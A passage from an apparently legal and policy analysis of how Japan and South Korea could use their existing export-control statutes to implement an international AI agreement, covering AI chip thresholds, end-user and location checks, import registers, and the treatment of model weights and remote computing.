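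Japanese suppliers lost business as a result. Sales at Stella Chemifa, which makes hydrogen fluoride, fell 21% and its operating profit fell 88% in the third quarter of 2019, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. But by 2022 South Korea's efforts to replace Japanese products had stalled and imports from Japan were rising again, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*.

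### The reversals of 2023

Yoon Suk Yeol became South Korea's president in May 2022 and met Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, in Tokyo on 16 March 2023. One week later, METI made the three materials eligible for bulk licences again. METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) shows that it changed only circulars and guidelines, and that the changes took effect the same day.

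South Korea restored Japan to its top group on 24 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Reinstate Japan's White List from the 24th*. Officials from the two ministries had been meeting since 10 April to compare their export controls. After eight days of talks, METI concluded that South Korea's controls were as effective as Japan's. On 28 April it published a draft Cabinet Order to put South Korea back on the trusted list, according to METI's *Call for Public Comments on the Bill for the Cabinet Order* (2023). The cabinet approved the order on 27 June, and it took effect on 21 July, two days before Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment did.

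The table shows the number of days from each announcement to the date the change took effect, except for South Korea's restoration of Japan, where the count starts at the summit.

| Step | Legal instrument | Announced | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan requires individual licences for three materials | METI guidelines | 1 July 2019 | 4 July 2019 | 3 |
| Japan removes South Korea from its trusted list | Cabinet Order | 1 July 2019 | 28 August 2019 | 58 |
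| South Korea moves Japan to a lower group | Public Notice | 12 August 2019 | 18 September 2019 | 37 |
| Japan allows bulk licences for the three materials | METI circulars and guidelines | 23 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 0 |
| South Korea restores Japan to the top group | Public Notice | 16 March 2023 (summit) | 24 April 2023 | 39 |
| Japan restores South Korea to its trusted list | Cabinet Order | 28 April 2023 | 21 July 2023 | 84 |

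METI's circulars and guidelines took at most three days, a South Korean Public Notice took five or six weeks, and a Japanese Cabinet Order took two to three months. Japan took 26 days longer to restore South Korea to its white list than to remove it. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Restores South Korea to White List After 4 Years* reports that Japan also obtained South Korea's agreement to further reviews, and that Trade Minister Nishimura said Japan would press for a response if it found inappropriate exports from South Korea to third countries.

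### Controls on Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Japan's cabinet approved export bans on four dates between 26 February and 8 March, and the amended Export Trade Control Order took effect on 18 March, according to Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu's *Japan's Economic Sanctions against Russia*. The order took effect 22 days after the invasion, too soon for a 30-day consultation. The bans covered everything on the regimes' control lists, as well as ordinary semiconductors and computers, oil refining equipment, and all exports to named military bodies.

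Some later rounds were even faster. Japan announced a ban on advanced goods such as quantum computers on 13 May 2022 and enforced it seven days later, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan*. Another ban, announced on 26 September, took effect after 11 days.

Japan banned exports to Russia under Article 48(3), the treaty clause for goods, on the ground that the bans contributed to international peace efforts. METI cited this ground in March 2023 when it banned 418 more types of industrial and consumer goods, including excavators, aircraft engines, binoculars and toys. The cabinet approved the plan on 28 February, and the ban took effect 38 days later, on 7 April. In January 2025 the government's spokesman again called new sanctions a contribution to international peace efforts, according to ABC News' *Japan imposes new sanctions on Russia*.

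Japan coordinated these bans with the United States and European countries, but no treaty or UN resolution required them, so they are a good precedent for an AI agreement that is only political. They already cover much of the relevant hardware, because the list of industrial goods includes integrated circuits, computers and chipmaking equipment.

METI could write that list quickly because it used customs tariff codes instead of technical specifications. A tariff code doesn't distinguish an AI chip from a washing machine chip, but it doesn't need to if the aim is to stop sales of both to Russia. An agreement that restricted only advanced chips would need specifications, so METI's usual four months is a better guide to how long writing its control list would take.

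By January 2025, the bans on named organisations covered 559 in Russia, 27 in Belarus and 47 in other countries (25 of them in China), according to METI's *Japan's Export and Import measures against Russia and Belarus (Overview)*. Japan could try the same method to match the factory-specific bans in the American MATCH Act, which it cannot do through its control list. But the cabinet would have to argue that stopping sales to a Chinese chipmaker contributes to international peace efforts, which would be harder than making that argument about a company supplying Russia's army.

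South Korea relied on situational permits instead. According to Yoon & Yang, its list for Russia grew from 57 items in 2022 to 1,402 and was still that length in September 2026. The largest known expansion came on 24 April 2023, when the notice that restored Japan's preferential status also added 741 items, including memory chips, machine tools and cars worth over $50,000. The controls on them took effect four days later.

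The 2023 equipment controls were therefore slow by the standards of these statutes, but the sanctions on Russia were easier to impose. When Japan first acted against Russia, it could apply an existing control list to a new destination. Few exporters wanted to defend the trade in public, and the allies had already agreed on the aim. An AI agreement might also win broad support, but it would affect much larger markets than Russia.

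### North Korea and binding obligations

Japan and South Korea have both used these statutes to carry out binding international obligations, most clearly in their sanctions on North Korea. UN Security Council resolutions bind all member states, and Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have effective export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Japan sanctions North Korea on three legal grounds. It bans all trade under Article 10. According to Global Sanctions, it also enforces UN sanctions as an international obligation and takes further measures against the missile programme as a contribution to peace efforts. The cabinet alone could end the trade ban, but Japan would still have to enforce the UN sanctions.

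South Korea's trade ministry keeps a special watchlist for North Korea in its notice on special trade measures. Before 2023 the list had 89 nuclear items, 41 missile items and 60 submarine items. In April 2023 the ministry proposed adding 77 satellite items, which would bring the total to 267. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry based the addition on Resolution 2270 of 2016, which covers any item that a member state judges useful to North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, even if it is on no international list.

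An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by fixing the aim and letting each ministry choose the items. Ministries could then keep up with new hardware without renegotiating the treaty, but one country might control a chip that another sold freely. South Korea tried to reduce the risk of this kind of mismatch by sharing its satellite list in advance with allied countries that make the items.

The obligation has also lasted. South Korea was still adding items seven years after Resolution 2270, under its second new president since then.

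### Chinese measures against Japan

A government that restricts technology exports has to consider how China might respond. In 2026 China took two sets of measures that show what it can do to Japanese companies, although it did not present either as a response to chip controls.

In June, China put 20 Japanese entities on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist. It cited national security and the need for stronger oversight of dual-use exports, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026).

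On 8 September China began to require cash deposits of up to 99.2% of a shipment's value on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chipmakers use to form thin films on wafers. China said that Japanese companies had dumped the chemical and harmed its domestic industry, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). The deposits are provisional until China finishes its investigation. Japan protested and promised to respond appropriately.

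The same article describes the anti-dumping investigation as one of several Chinese measures against Japan. It traces the strained relations to November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, suggested that Japanese forces could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. The measures are therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to chip controls specifically. They may also hurt Chinese chipmakers, since Japan is the leading producer of the purest dichlorosilane.

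China would have less reason to retaliate against controls it had agreed to. If Japan and South Korea acted without China, however, their exporters could lose sales because of the controls and then face Chinese countermeasures. This would increase the pressure on ministers to withdraw the controls.

### How long would a commitment last?

The main drawback of delegated rules is that a new minister can withdraw them as easily as the last one made them. A minister may also be able to loosen controls without changing the rules, by approving more licences, and other countries might not notice for months.

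Export controls have been more durable in practice than the law alone would suggest. Japan's measures against South Korea survived two changes of prime minister, and Japan lifted them only after South Korea elected a president who wanted better relations. The controls on Russia have also outlasted the governments that introduced them. Ministers need a reason to remove an existing control and usually want something in return.

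But these controls mainly targeted another country, and most domestic companies could tolerate them. An AI agreement might block some of SK hynix's or Tokyo Electron's most profitable sales, year after year. Their lobbying would give a new government a much stronger reason to withdraw than Stella Chemifa's losses gave Japan's government.

Withdrawing from the agreement would breach international law if the agreement were binding. Other parties could respond with the same kind of delegated rules, and South Korea's reply in 2019 suggests that they would need only a few weeks. Such rules could do serious harm to a country that depends on its partners for chips, machines or materials. Withdrawal also might not bring back old customers, as Japan's hydrogen fluoride exporters learned.

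A slower legal instrument can at least give other parties some warning of a change. METI can change a circular overnight, while a Cabinet Order normally requires a published draft and, in the dispute with South Korea, took at least 58 days. In South Korea, a Presidential Decree normally needs a longer consultation than a Public Notice. Partners worried about a sudden withdrawal could ask the two governments to put the main commitment in a Cabinet Order and a Presidential Decree, and leave only the technical details to the ministries.

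## Could the statutes carry obligations on AI chips?

Both countries already require licences to export AI chips, so neither needs new legislation for commitment 1. Commitment 5, a register of where companies hold advanced chips, is much harder to implement because it concerns machines that stay in Japanese and South Korean data centres. The two governments could use import controls to build part of the register, but these would mostly miss chips that are already in the country or are transferred within it.

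### How the two lists define an AI chip

Japan first listed AI chips on 28 May 2025. The September 2024 additions included quantum computers but no AI chips, according to METI's slides on that round. Under the 2025 entry, a chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. Its TPP had to be at least 6,000. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory, according to METI's slides on the 2025 changes. The bandwidth test picks out chips that work well in large groups. A big training run splits its work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results.

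METI needed only an ordinance for this, because the cabinet's table already had a heading for integrated circuits. The same package added computers that contain the chips, according to METI's summary. Without that entry, the control would not have covered many AI chips, since exporters usually ship them inside servers.

Less than nine months later, METI changed the entry. Since 14 February 2026, the bandwidth test appears to be gone, which leaves a TPP of 6,000 as the only threshold. METI's corrected circular supports this reading, because it also deletes the sentence on how to measure transfer rates. METI describes the change in its slides as a revision of wording, but removing the test extends the entry to every chip that meets the TPP threshold, even if its connections are slow. The 2025 entry also covered processors that compute with analog circuits, which the new entry may exclude because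 it requires at least one digital processing unit.

South Korea's entry, 3A903, used the same two tests with the same numbers. It may be one of the 21 items that the trade ministry added in February 2025, which would mean South Korea listed AI chips three months before Japan. In July 2026 the ministry proposed a new entry, 3A501.a.16, that keeps only the TPP test, according to BKL. Another new entry, 4A507, would cover computers and components that contain the chips. The ministry planned to bring both into force on 1 September, but it isn't clear whether it did. If not, South Korea still controls fewer AI chips than Japan.

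Some chips below the threshold still need a South Korean permit because they have built-in security functions. A researcher at the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry told companies in November 2026 that the agency had classified some of these chips as strategic items for this reason (김, 2026, *해외서 AI 접속만 해도 수출통제?*). Exceptions can apply if a product uses encryption only to authenticate users or detect tampering.

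### Calculating TPP

METI's current circular defines the measure like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the figure on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication.

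If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPP. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest resulting TPP counts. The exporter has to use the manufacturer's highest claimed speed, but can leave out gains from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros.

A chip reaches 6,000 with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 375 trillion at 16 bits. METI first published the 16-bit example with 150 MacTOPS and later corrected it to 187.5. The original figure gives 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold the United States adopted in 2023, so METI had apparently adapted the American example and overlooked one figure.

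The definition of total processing performance (TPP) matters as much as the threshold. Until February 2026, Japan calculated TPP by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. Many chips multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. Read literally, the old definition gave such a chip a TPP of 200 × 32 = 6,400 if it performed 200 trillion operations per second. The new definition gives it 200 × 8 = 1,600. An AI agreement that fixed a threshold without a formula could therefore cover a chip in one country but not in another.

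### Four chips under the South Korean tests

The table applies METI's formula to both versions of the South Korean entry. The figures for the H100 and the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, come from Nvidia. Those for the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, are commonly reported figures.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Main link to other chips | Permit under TPP and bandwidth test? | Permit under TPP test alone? |
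|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 128 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The H800 is the best argument for dropping the bandwidth test. It computes as fast as the H100, but its total bandwidth is below the 600 GB/s threshold, even including the 128 GB/s connection to the rest of the server. Nvidia limited the bandwidth because the American rules of October 2022 had a similar test. The United States dropped that test a year later, so it is odd that Japan introduced one in 2025.

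The drawback of the simpler test is that it covers consumer products. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, but this assumes sparsity, so the exporter can halve it to 1,676. Multiplying that by the operations' bit length of 4 gives 6,704, which is still above the threshold of 6,000. Unless the ministry makes an exception, a South Korean shop would need a permit to sell the card to a customer abroad.

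Both versions of the entry also miss some useful chips. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, which exceeds the American threshold but not the Japanese or South Korean one. The H20's processor is slow enough to fall far short of all three thresholds, but the chip is good at running finished models because it has a lot of fast memory, which TPP doesn't measure.

If an agreement set a lower threshold, METI could adopt it by ordinance. The South Korean ministry could adopt it in the Public Notice if the agreement counted as comparable multilateral cooperation. Commitment 1 is therefore the easiest of the six to implement, along with the licensing of chipmaking equipment. But it would achieve less than it seems to, because most of the world's leading AI chips are made in Taiwan. Japanese and South Korean export licences apply mainly to re-exports of imported hardware and to the products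 of a few domestic designers.

### High-bandwidth memory

South Korea has far more influence over the memory in AI chips than over the chips themselves. But neither country appears to list high-bandwidth memory separately. METI's additions between 2024 and February 2026 don't include it, and BKL's summary of the South Korean draft doesn't mention it. The entries for AI chips cover the memory only once it is combined with a processor. A South Korean manufacturer therefore needs no permit under those entries to ship separate memory stacks to a packaging plant in Malaysia, although a catch-all control or American rules may still apply.

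Both governments could close this gap without their parliaments. In Japan, the stacks fall under the existing heading for integrated circuits, so METI could add them by ordinance. In South Korea, amending the Public Notice would again be enough if the agreement qualified. Officials would need a measure other than TPP, such as bandwidth per unit of package area. The United States has controlled memory stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre since December 2024.

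The obstacle is political, because memory for AI is one of South Korea's most profitable exports and a permit requirement would mean that SK hynix and Samsung needed the trade ministry's approval to sell to their largest customers. The ministry could issue general permits for trusted destinations, as Japan's METI did for chipmaking equipment, and still learn where the memory was going. That information might be useful even if the ministry never refused a permit.

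### Finding out who will use the chip

A licence is only useful if the government knows who will end up with the chip. METI already has suitable conditions for other goods. Exporters can ship certain pressure gauges for chip factories to some destinations under a bulk licence, but they have to do the following, according to METI's circular:

- get a written pledge from the end user before exporting
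- notify METI in advance
- report their shipments every six months, and at any other time if METI asks
- sell only to a known buyer, and not to a distributor's stock

METI could attach the same conditions to bulk licences for AI chips by amending a circular. South Korea's draft notice would likewise require exporters to identify the end user before they apply for a permit.

Companies may find this difficult. According to 김, an employee of a South Korean chip designer said at the November event that a company selling servers to foreign brokers or cloud providers can hardly find out who will use the servers and for what. Japan's rule against selling to stock would solve the problem with brokers, because the exporter couldn't ship until the broker had named a buyer.

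It would not solve the problem with cloud providers. METI has said that an end user is in principle whoever consumes or processes the goods, which suggests that the end user is the data centre operator rather than its customers. A ministry could still ask the operator to describe its customers before granting a licence. The United States went further in November 2026. Foreign data centres that sell large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies now need American permission to obtain advanced chips, according to *美, 中 AI칩 우회접근 통제 강화…5개국 선적 허가제 도입* (진, 2026).

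### Resale and location

Japan and South Korea can restrict resale abroad only through the exporter, since neither METI's licence conditions nor the duties in the South Korean draft bind a foreign company directly. The exporter can write the restriction into the sales contract and require the customer to impose it on the next buyer, but the restriction becomes harder to enforce with each further sale.

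The ministries' main sanction is to refuse future licences. This should work fairly well against a large data centre operator that expects to buy more chips, but it does little against a smuggler who sets up a company for a single purchase.

Location checks would make resale easier to detect. Japan has a precedent in machine tools, which can make parts for nuclear centrifuges. Manufacturers fit some of these tools with relocation detectors, which detect when a machine is moved and typically lock it until the manufacturer clears the new site. In May 2025, METI let exporters send machine tools with these detectors to certain countries under a simpler bulk licence, according to its summary. Exporters using this licence had to report to METI every six months.

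METI could offer exporters of AI chips the same bargain, with a bulk licence for chips that can prove where they are and individual licences for the rest. One method works as follows:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has extracted the key. The method can often show that a chip is still in the right country, but not that it is in the right building.

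Chips are harder to monitor than machine tools. A large data centre contains tens of thousands of them, and one person can carry several in a bag. The manufacturer also has to build in the secret key, and most manufacturers are not Japanese, so METI can require only functions that their chips support. For older chips, it would have to rely on written reports with serial numbers, perhaps backed up by visits from the exporter's engineers.

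Article 67 requires such conditions to be the minimum necessary. Reports every six months should meet that test, because METI already requires them for much less sensitive goods. The draft treaty's interval of 90 days is also defensible, since chips are easier to move than machine tools. Continuous tracking is more doubtful, and METI would have to explain why periodic checks weren't enough. Its best argument is that it could otherwise refuse the licence, which would burden the exporter far more. That argument is weaker for exports to a trusted ally, because METI would normally approve the sale anyway.

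South Korea's Decree already provides for conditional permits, although the ministry would still have to keep the burden on exporters light.

Neither country could apply new conditions to everyone at once. When METI moved some goods to a stricter bulk licence in May 2025, it let exporters use their old licences for another six months. If the rule took four months to make and had a similar transition, some exporters would not have to comply until ten months after the draft.

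### An import rule as a chip register

Import approvals might produce the register in commitment 5, which export licences can't do. Both statutes let ministers restrict imports to meet treaty obligations, and most of the advanced AI chips in Japanese and South Korean data centres come from abroad. If every importer had to apply for approval, the government would learn about each chip as it arrived. This use of import approvals is inferred from the wording of the statutes, and neither government seems to have used them to register computers.

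In Japan, the cabinet would first require approval for imports of chips and servers above a TPP threshold. METI could approve every application automatically, as long as the importer stated the serial numbers, the operator and the site. It could later use its reporting power under Article 55-8 to demand updates, because importing the chips would clearly be an action the Act covers.

If METI requires the updates under Article 55-8, failing to file them is a crime. If it instead made them a condition of the approval, a company that broke the condition would face only a small civil fine. Even the criminal penalty is a weak deterrent for a company with a billion-dollar data centre, although few large companies would want a conviction.

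South Korea's minister could restrict imports under Article 11(1)1 if the treaty were binding. Without a binding treaty, the president would first have to add a suitable ground to the Decree. To record imports, the ministry could start with an existing form. Importers of strategic items can use it to ask the government to confirm what they are importing and why, usually because the supplier's government wants this assurance. The July 2026 draft would add the item's control number to the form, according to BKL, so officials could identify the applications for AI chips. The ministry would have to make the form compulsory to get a complete record.

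The best precedent is Japan's treatment of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To carry out the Montreal Protocol, Japan requires import approval for them under Article 52, the same clause that an AI chip rule would use. Sorting chips by performance at the border also has a precedent. Yang (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States imposed a tariff on imports of high-end chips that meet certain performance benchmarks, and on devices containing them. Customs officers can check a declared model against a list, even though they can't measure TPP themselves.

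A critic could object that the treaty would require a register, not an import restriction, so ministers would be using a border power to regulate domestic companies. Automatic approval partly answers this, because it would hardly restrict trade. The objection would be much stronger if METI began to refuse approvals because it disliked what an operator was training.

### Chips that an import rule would miss

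The register would be empty when an import rule took effect, but the draft treaty calls for a full one within 120 days. METI could try to fill it by demanding past sales records from importers under Article 55-8. Those records would show who first bought the chips but not where they are now. South Korea's minister could only request the data, under Article 9. The unregistered share of computing power would shrink as companies bought new hardware. If a country's total computing power doubled every year, the chips it had before the rule would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years.

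Domestically made chips are a smaller problem for now. A South Korean designer that has its chips made in Taiwan imports them like anyone else. But if Samsung makes and packages a chip in South Korea for a South Korean data centre, the chip never crosses a border. Japan could face the same problem if Rapidus, a chipmaker that its government is subsidising, succeeds.

Domestic resale is the hardest gap to close. Many importers are distributors who sell the servers on, and the next owner has imported nothing. METI could respond by approving imports only for a named operator, mirroring its export rule against selling to stock. It could also require the operator to report any sale. But the new owner would have no duty to report a later move, unless METI could treat it as a related person under Article 55-8. Someone who wanted to build a secret cluster could buy used servers from several companies.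 The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, or 253,184 TPP, is only two standard eight-chip servers.

Closing either gap would require a statute that covers domestic companies. Japan's Diet passed one in 1988 to control production under the Montreal Protocol, although the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act was enough for imports. It passed another in 1995 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare relevant chemical plants and admit inspectors. An import rule could still help an AI agreement by recording new chips while the parliaments debated a proper register.

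The table shows what each duty would require. "Now" means a ministry can act through an ordinance, notice, circular or licence condition. In South Korea, changes to the control list also depend on whether the agreement counts as comparable multilateral cooperation.

| Duty | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| License exports of AI chips above a TPP threshold | Now (already in force) | Now (already in force) |
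| Lower the threshold or add high-bandwidth memory | Now | Now |
| Identify end users of exported chips | Now | Now |
| Restrict resale abroad | Now, but binding only on the exporter | Now, but binding only on the exporter |
| Report or verify the location of exported chips | Now, if it is the minimum necessary | Now |
| Register newly imported chips | Cabinet Order | Now with a binding treaty, otherwise Decree |
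| Register chips already in the country | Partly now, through past importers; a full register needs legislation | Voluntary with a trade-related treaty; a compulsory register needs legislation |
| Register chips made or resold at home | Needs legislation | Needs legislation |
| Give companies' confidential data to an international body | Needs legislation or companies' consent | Needs a clear treaty rule, legislation or companies' consent |

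## Could they carry obligations on AI models and remote computing?

Japan could probably license transfers of model weights (commitment 3) and remote computing sold to foreign customers (commitment 4) without a new statute, but it would need Cabinet Orders and some broad readings of the Act. South Korea's minister could bring weights under the Foreign Trade Act more easily, because the Decree lets the minister name new kinds of digital data. South Korea would need a binding treaty or an amended Decree to restrict computing services. Neither statute lets ministers limit a training run at home (commitment 6), because nothing crosses a border.

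### Are weights technology, a program or neither?

Neither country appears to list model weights today. Article 6 of the Japanese Act defines goods as "movables" in Japanese Law Translation's text, so a file cannot be a good. For the Act to control model weights, they would have to count as specified technology, which METI interprets as including programs.

METI's notice on technology transfers, in the version that took effect in September 2024, defines technology as specific information necessary for designing, manufacturing or using goods. An exporter can provide it as technical help or as technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, manuals and "models". The word "models" does not settle whether the definition covers AI models, since the rest of the list suggests that METI means engineering models.

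The best argument for treating weights as technology relies on the word "use", which the notice defines to include operating a product. Japan lists computers that contain powerful AI chips. A company that buys one to run a particular AI model needs the model's weights, so the weights are arguably information necessary to use a listed good.

The argument that the controls don't cover model weights seems stronger. According to CISTEC's guide to the Act, the controls cover information that someone needs to reach the controlled level of performance, or that relates directly to the controlled goods. An AI chip has the same total processing performance (TPP) whatever model it runs, so the weights aren't needed to reach that level. The weights also don't contain instructions for operating the computer.

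A model trained only to design missile parts is a harder case, because its weights would in some sense contain design information, though nobody could read it off the file. METI might find it easier to control the model's output, because a design for a listed missile part already counts as specified technology.

Weights might instead count as a program. The notice defines a program as a series of instructions for a specific process, in a form that an electronic device can execute or that can be converted into one. A weight file contains numbers and no instructions. The instructions for combining those numbers with the user's input are in a separate, fairly short program.

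But that short program is useless without the weights, and two models with very different abilities can use the same program. METI's notice also offers some support for treating the program and its weights together. It counts the data normally needed to run a program as part of the program when explaining which forms an applicant must file. This rule only covers paperwork, and METI's definition of a program doesn't mention data, but the rule shows that METI has already had to deal with programs that come with data.

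Even if weights are a program, Article 25 covers only technology for a specified type of goods. The cabinet would probably have to add an entry linking weights to hardware, for example "programs and associated data for running AI models on listed computers", with a threshold for the computing power used in training. The 2025 package, which added several kinds of chip design software to the list, provides some precedent. A new entry for weights could take about as long, roughly four months. An exporter facing prison could still argue that the entry went beyond the Act, and vague definitions are a particular problem in criminal cases.

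If a court rejected both readings, the government could turn to Article 25(6), the treaty clause on services. Sending weights to a foreign company surely counts as a service because it provides a benefit. So if a transfer falls outside paragraph 1 because weights aren't technology, it should fall under paragraph 6.

The classification still matters because paragraph 6 is weaker. It requires a treaty or one of the other grounds in that clause, and its maximum sentence is three years instead of seven. It also lacks a rule like the one in paragraph 3 on sending technology abroad before the exporter has settled who will receive it.

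### How a licence for weights would work in Japan

METI could use its existing licensing procedure. An applicant for a technology licence must describe the technology and the recipient's owners, officers and main customers, and must usually submit a pledge from the recipient not to pass the technology on. METI can also attach conditions to the licence, which for model weights could include security standards for the recipient's data centre.

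The notice also contains a precedent for treating parties and non-parties differently. To carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, METI refuses all licences for technology related to certain chemicals unless the destination is in one of three groups of countries. METI could create a similar automatic refusal for model weights by amending only the notice.

A Japanese developer could not easily avoid the licence by keeping its weights abroad. METI's notice covers technology that a company obtains in one foreign country and provides in another without bringing it into Japan. Article 5 of the Act also applies to what a Japanese company's employees do abroad on the company's business.

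The larger gap is that a licence rule doesn't cover theft. METI defines a transaction as something both parties have agreed to, whether or not anyone pays. A hacker who copies weights from a server in Tokyo has no agreement with the developer, so the developer has not made an unlicensed transfer. Commitment 3 exists mainly to stop weights from reaching people who shouldn't have them, and a licence rule does that only for deliberate transfers, so other laws would have to require developers to protect the weights.

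### South Korea's wider category

South Korea's minister can designate digital data as "intangible goods in an electronic form". Article 4 of the Decree, in the Republic of Korea's 2017 text, defines such data broadly, as anything obtained by digitally processing codes, letters, sounds or images. Model weights are data produced by processing text and images during training, so the minister could designate them without deciding whether they are software.

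The wording probably covers more than digital content such as music, films and e-books, because Article 4 also lets the minister designate anything similar to software or such data. Digital content does seem to be what the wording was written for.

Designation would only make sending weights abroad count as an export. To require a permit, the minister would also have to put weights on the control list, and can do that only if an export control regime or comparable multilateral cooperation covers them. No regime appears to cover them, but an AI agreement between several governments that included commitment 3 would probably meet this condition.

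The minister could instead list weights as technology, but would face much the same problem as METI. The South Korean list follows the regimes, which define technology by its connection to products. Even listed software tends to be connected to products. Kim, in *Martial Arts and Software Strategic Items Export Control System Briefing Session Held*, gives the examples a trade association presented to software companies: switches, routers, radio jamming devices and encryption equipment.

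### Foreign staff

The classification also determines which colleagues can work with the weights without a permit. In South Korea, a developer may need a permit to share weights with any foreign engineer if the weights count as technology, but only with non-residents if the weights count as electronic goods.

In Japan, a developer could normally share weights with any resident without a licence, even if they counted as specified technology. METI's notice makes exceptions for three kinds of resident:

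- someone who works for a foreign company or government under a contract
- someone who gets at least 25% of their annual income from a foreign government
- someone who acts in Japan on a foreign government's instructions or at its request

The first exception doesn't apply if everyone has agreed that the Japanese employer's instructions take priority, or if the employer and the foreign company belong to the same corporate group. An American AI company's Japanese subsidiary could therefore usually share weights with staff in Japan who also have a contract with the parent.

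Employers have a modest duty to check. They ask new staff to sign a form declaring whether they fall under either of the first two exceptions, and require them to report changes. Employers generally don't have to investigate further unless METI contacts them about a particular person. These checks might be enough for ordinary industrial know-how, but a government that considered a model dangerous would probably want stricter ones.

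### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Japan's controls would not currently stop them. METI exempts transfers of published technology and transfers a developer makes in order to publish. Under its notice, uploading information so that anyone can get it free of charge and without restriction is not a controlled transmission.

If METI listed weights and kept this exemption, a developer would need a licence to send a model to one Chinese company but not to publish it for anyone to download. A developer that expected a refusal could publish the model instead, which would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to keep powerful models from spreading.

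The exemption has limits. If a developer approves each user before download or charges for access, the file is not freely available without restriction, so the developer might need a licence. A company that modifies a published model and keeps the new weights private probably couldn't rely on the exemption for the new version.

METI could also narrow the exemption without the cabinet or the Diet, because it created the exemption in a ministerial ordinance. It did so on the ground that such transfers do no particular harm to the Act's purpose, and it could decide that this isn't true of weights above some threshold. South Korea probably has a similar exemption, since the regimes exempt information in the public domain.

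Such a change would be controversial because researchers depend on published models and publication raises questions of free expression that a sale doesn't. It would also come too late for models that developers have already published.

### Using a model without receiving the weights

Most customers use a model by sending questions over the internet to a server that the developer controls, and they never receive the model's weights. METI decided in 2013 how the Act treats software that companies offer this way.

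According to its slides from November 2012, METI worried that cloud services could become a new loophole and wanted Japan's rules to match those of other countries. It published a draft notice on 9 April 2013 and the final notice on 21 June. The final notice took effect on 1 September, 145 days after the draft. It defined "providing" technology as putting it into a state in which others can use it. The draft had covered only things that benefit the other party, but METI dropped this condition to widen the definition, according to CISTEC.

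If a program is specified technology, letting a foreign customer use it online therefore requires a licence, even if the customer downloads nothing. METI had not found any service that caused concern, but it wanted the power in case one appeared. METI made this change in a notice, so it could probably adapt its reading to AI services in the same way.

An AI service would need a licence under this rule only if the model itself was listed. Even then, METI exempts certain off-the-shelf programs, and a service can rely on this exemption if it is open to every company and person without restriction. A public chatbot might qualify, but a model offered only to selected customers would not. Developers often restrict access to a model because they consider it dangerous, and METI would have to change the exemption to avoid penalising them for doing so.

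Under the notice, a Japanese developer that stores weights on a foreign company's servers for its own use doesn't need a licence unless it knows that the company reads or uses them. METI makes exceptions for some kinds of access, such as when a contract lets the company disclose data if a court demands it. But a foreign company that runs the model for its own customers is using the weights, so the developer would need a licence if METI had listed them.

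### Renting chips to foreign customers

Under commitment 4, the customer rents computing power and chooses what to run on it. METI has never clearly said how the Act applies to such rentals. In 2013 it promised to revise its guidance as necessary in light of other countries' rules, and CISTEC called for a clearer interpretation. The 2024 version of the notice still covers only storage and online software.

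Renting a chip remotely is not an export of goods, because the chip stays where it is. South Korea's Decree counts a lease as an export only if the goods move abroad.

Remote computing is probably not a transfer of technology either. According to CISTEC's guide, an engineer who goes abroad to repair a customer's machine without handing over any technical information is not providing technology. A data centre's customer likewise gets the benefit of a machine without learning how to make or run one. The provider usually supplies an operating system, which is a program. But CISTEC reports that the Wassenaar Arrangement removed operating systems and similar programs for using computers from its list in December 2012, so the operating system would be a weak basis for a control.

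Japan's Act is broad enough to cover remote computing as a service, because renting out computing power provides a benefit. Article 25(6) can apply if the cabinet makes the necessary order. A binding AI treaty would be the safest legal basis, though the Act's wording on peace efforts might be enough to support controls based on a political agreement.

The main weakness is that Article 25(6)'s coverage depends on who signs the contract. The article applies to dealings between a resident and a non-resident, and Article 6 treats a foreign company's branch in Japan as a resident. The table shows how these definitions apply to a Chinese customer.

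| Seller | Customer | Location of the chips | Could Article 25(6) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company | Chinese company in Shanghai | Osaka | Yes |
| Japanese company | Chinese company in Shanghai | Malaysia | Yes |
| Japanese branch of an American company | Chinese company in Shanghai | Osaka | Yes |
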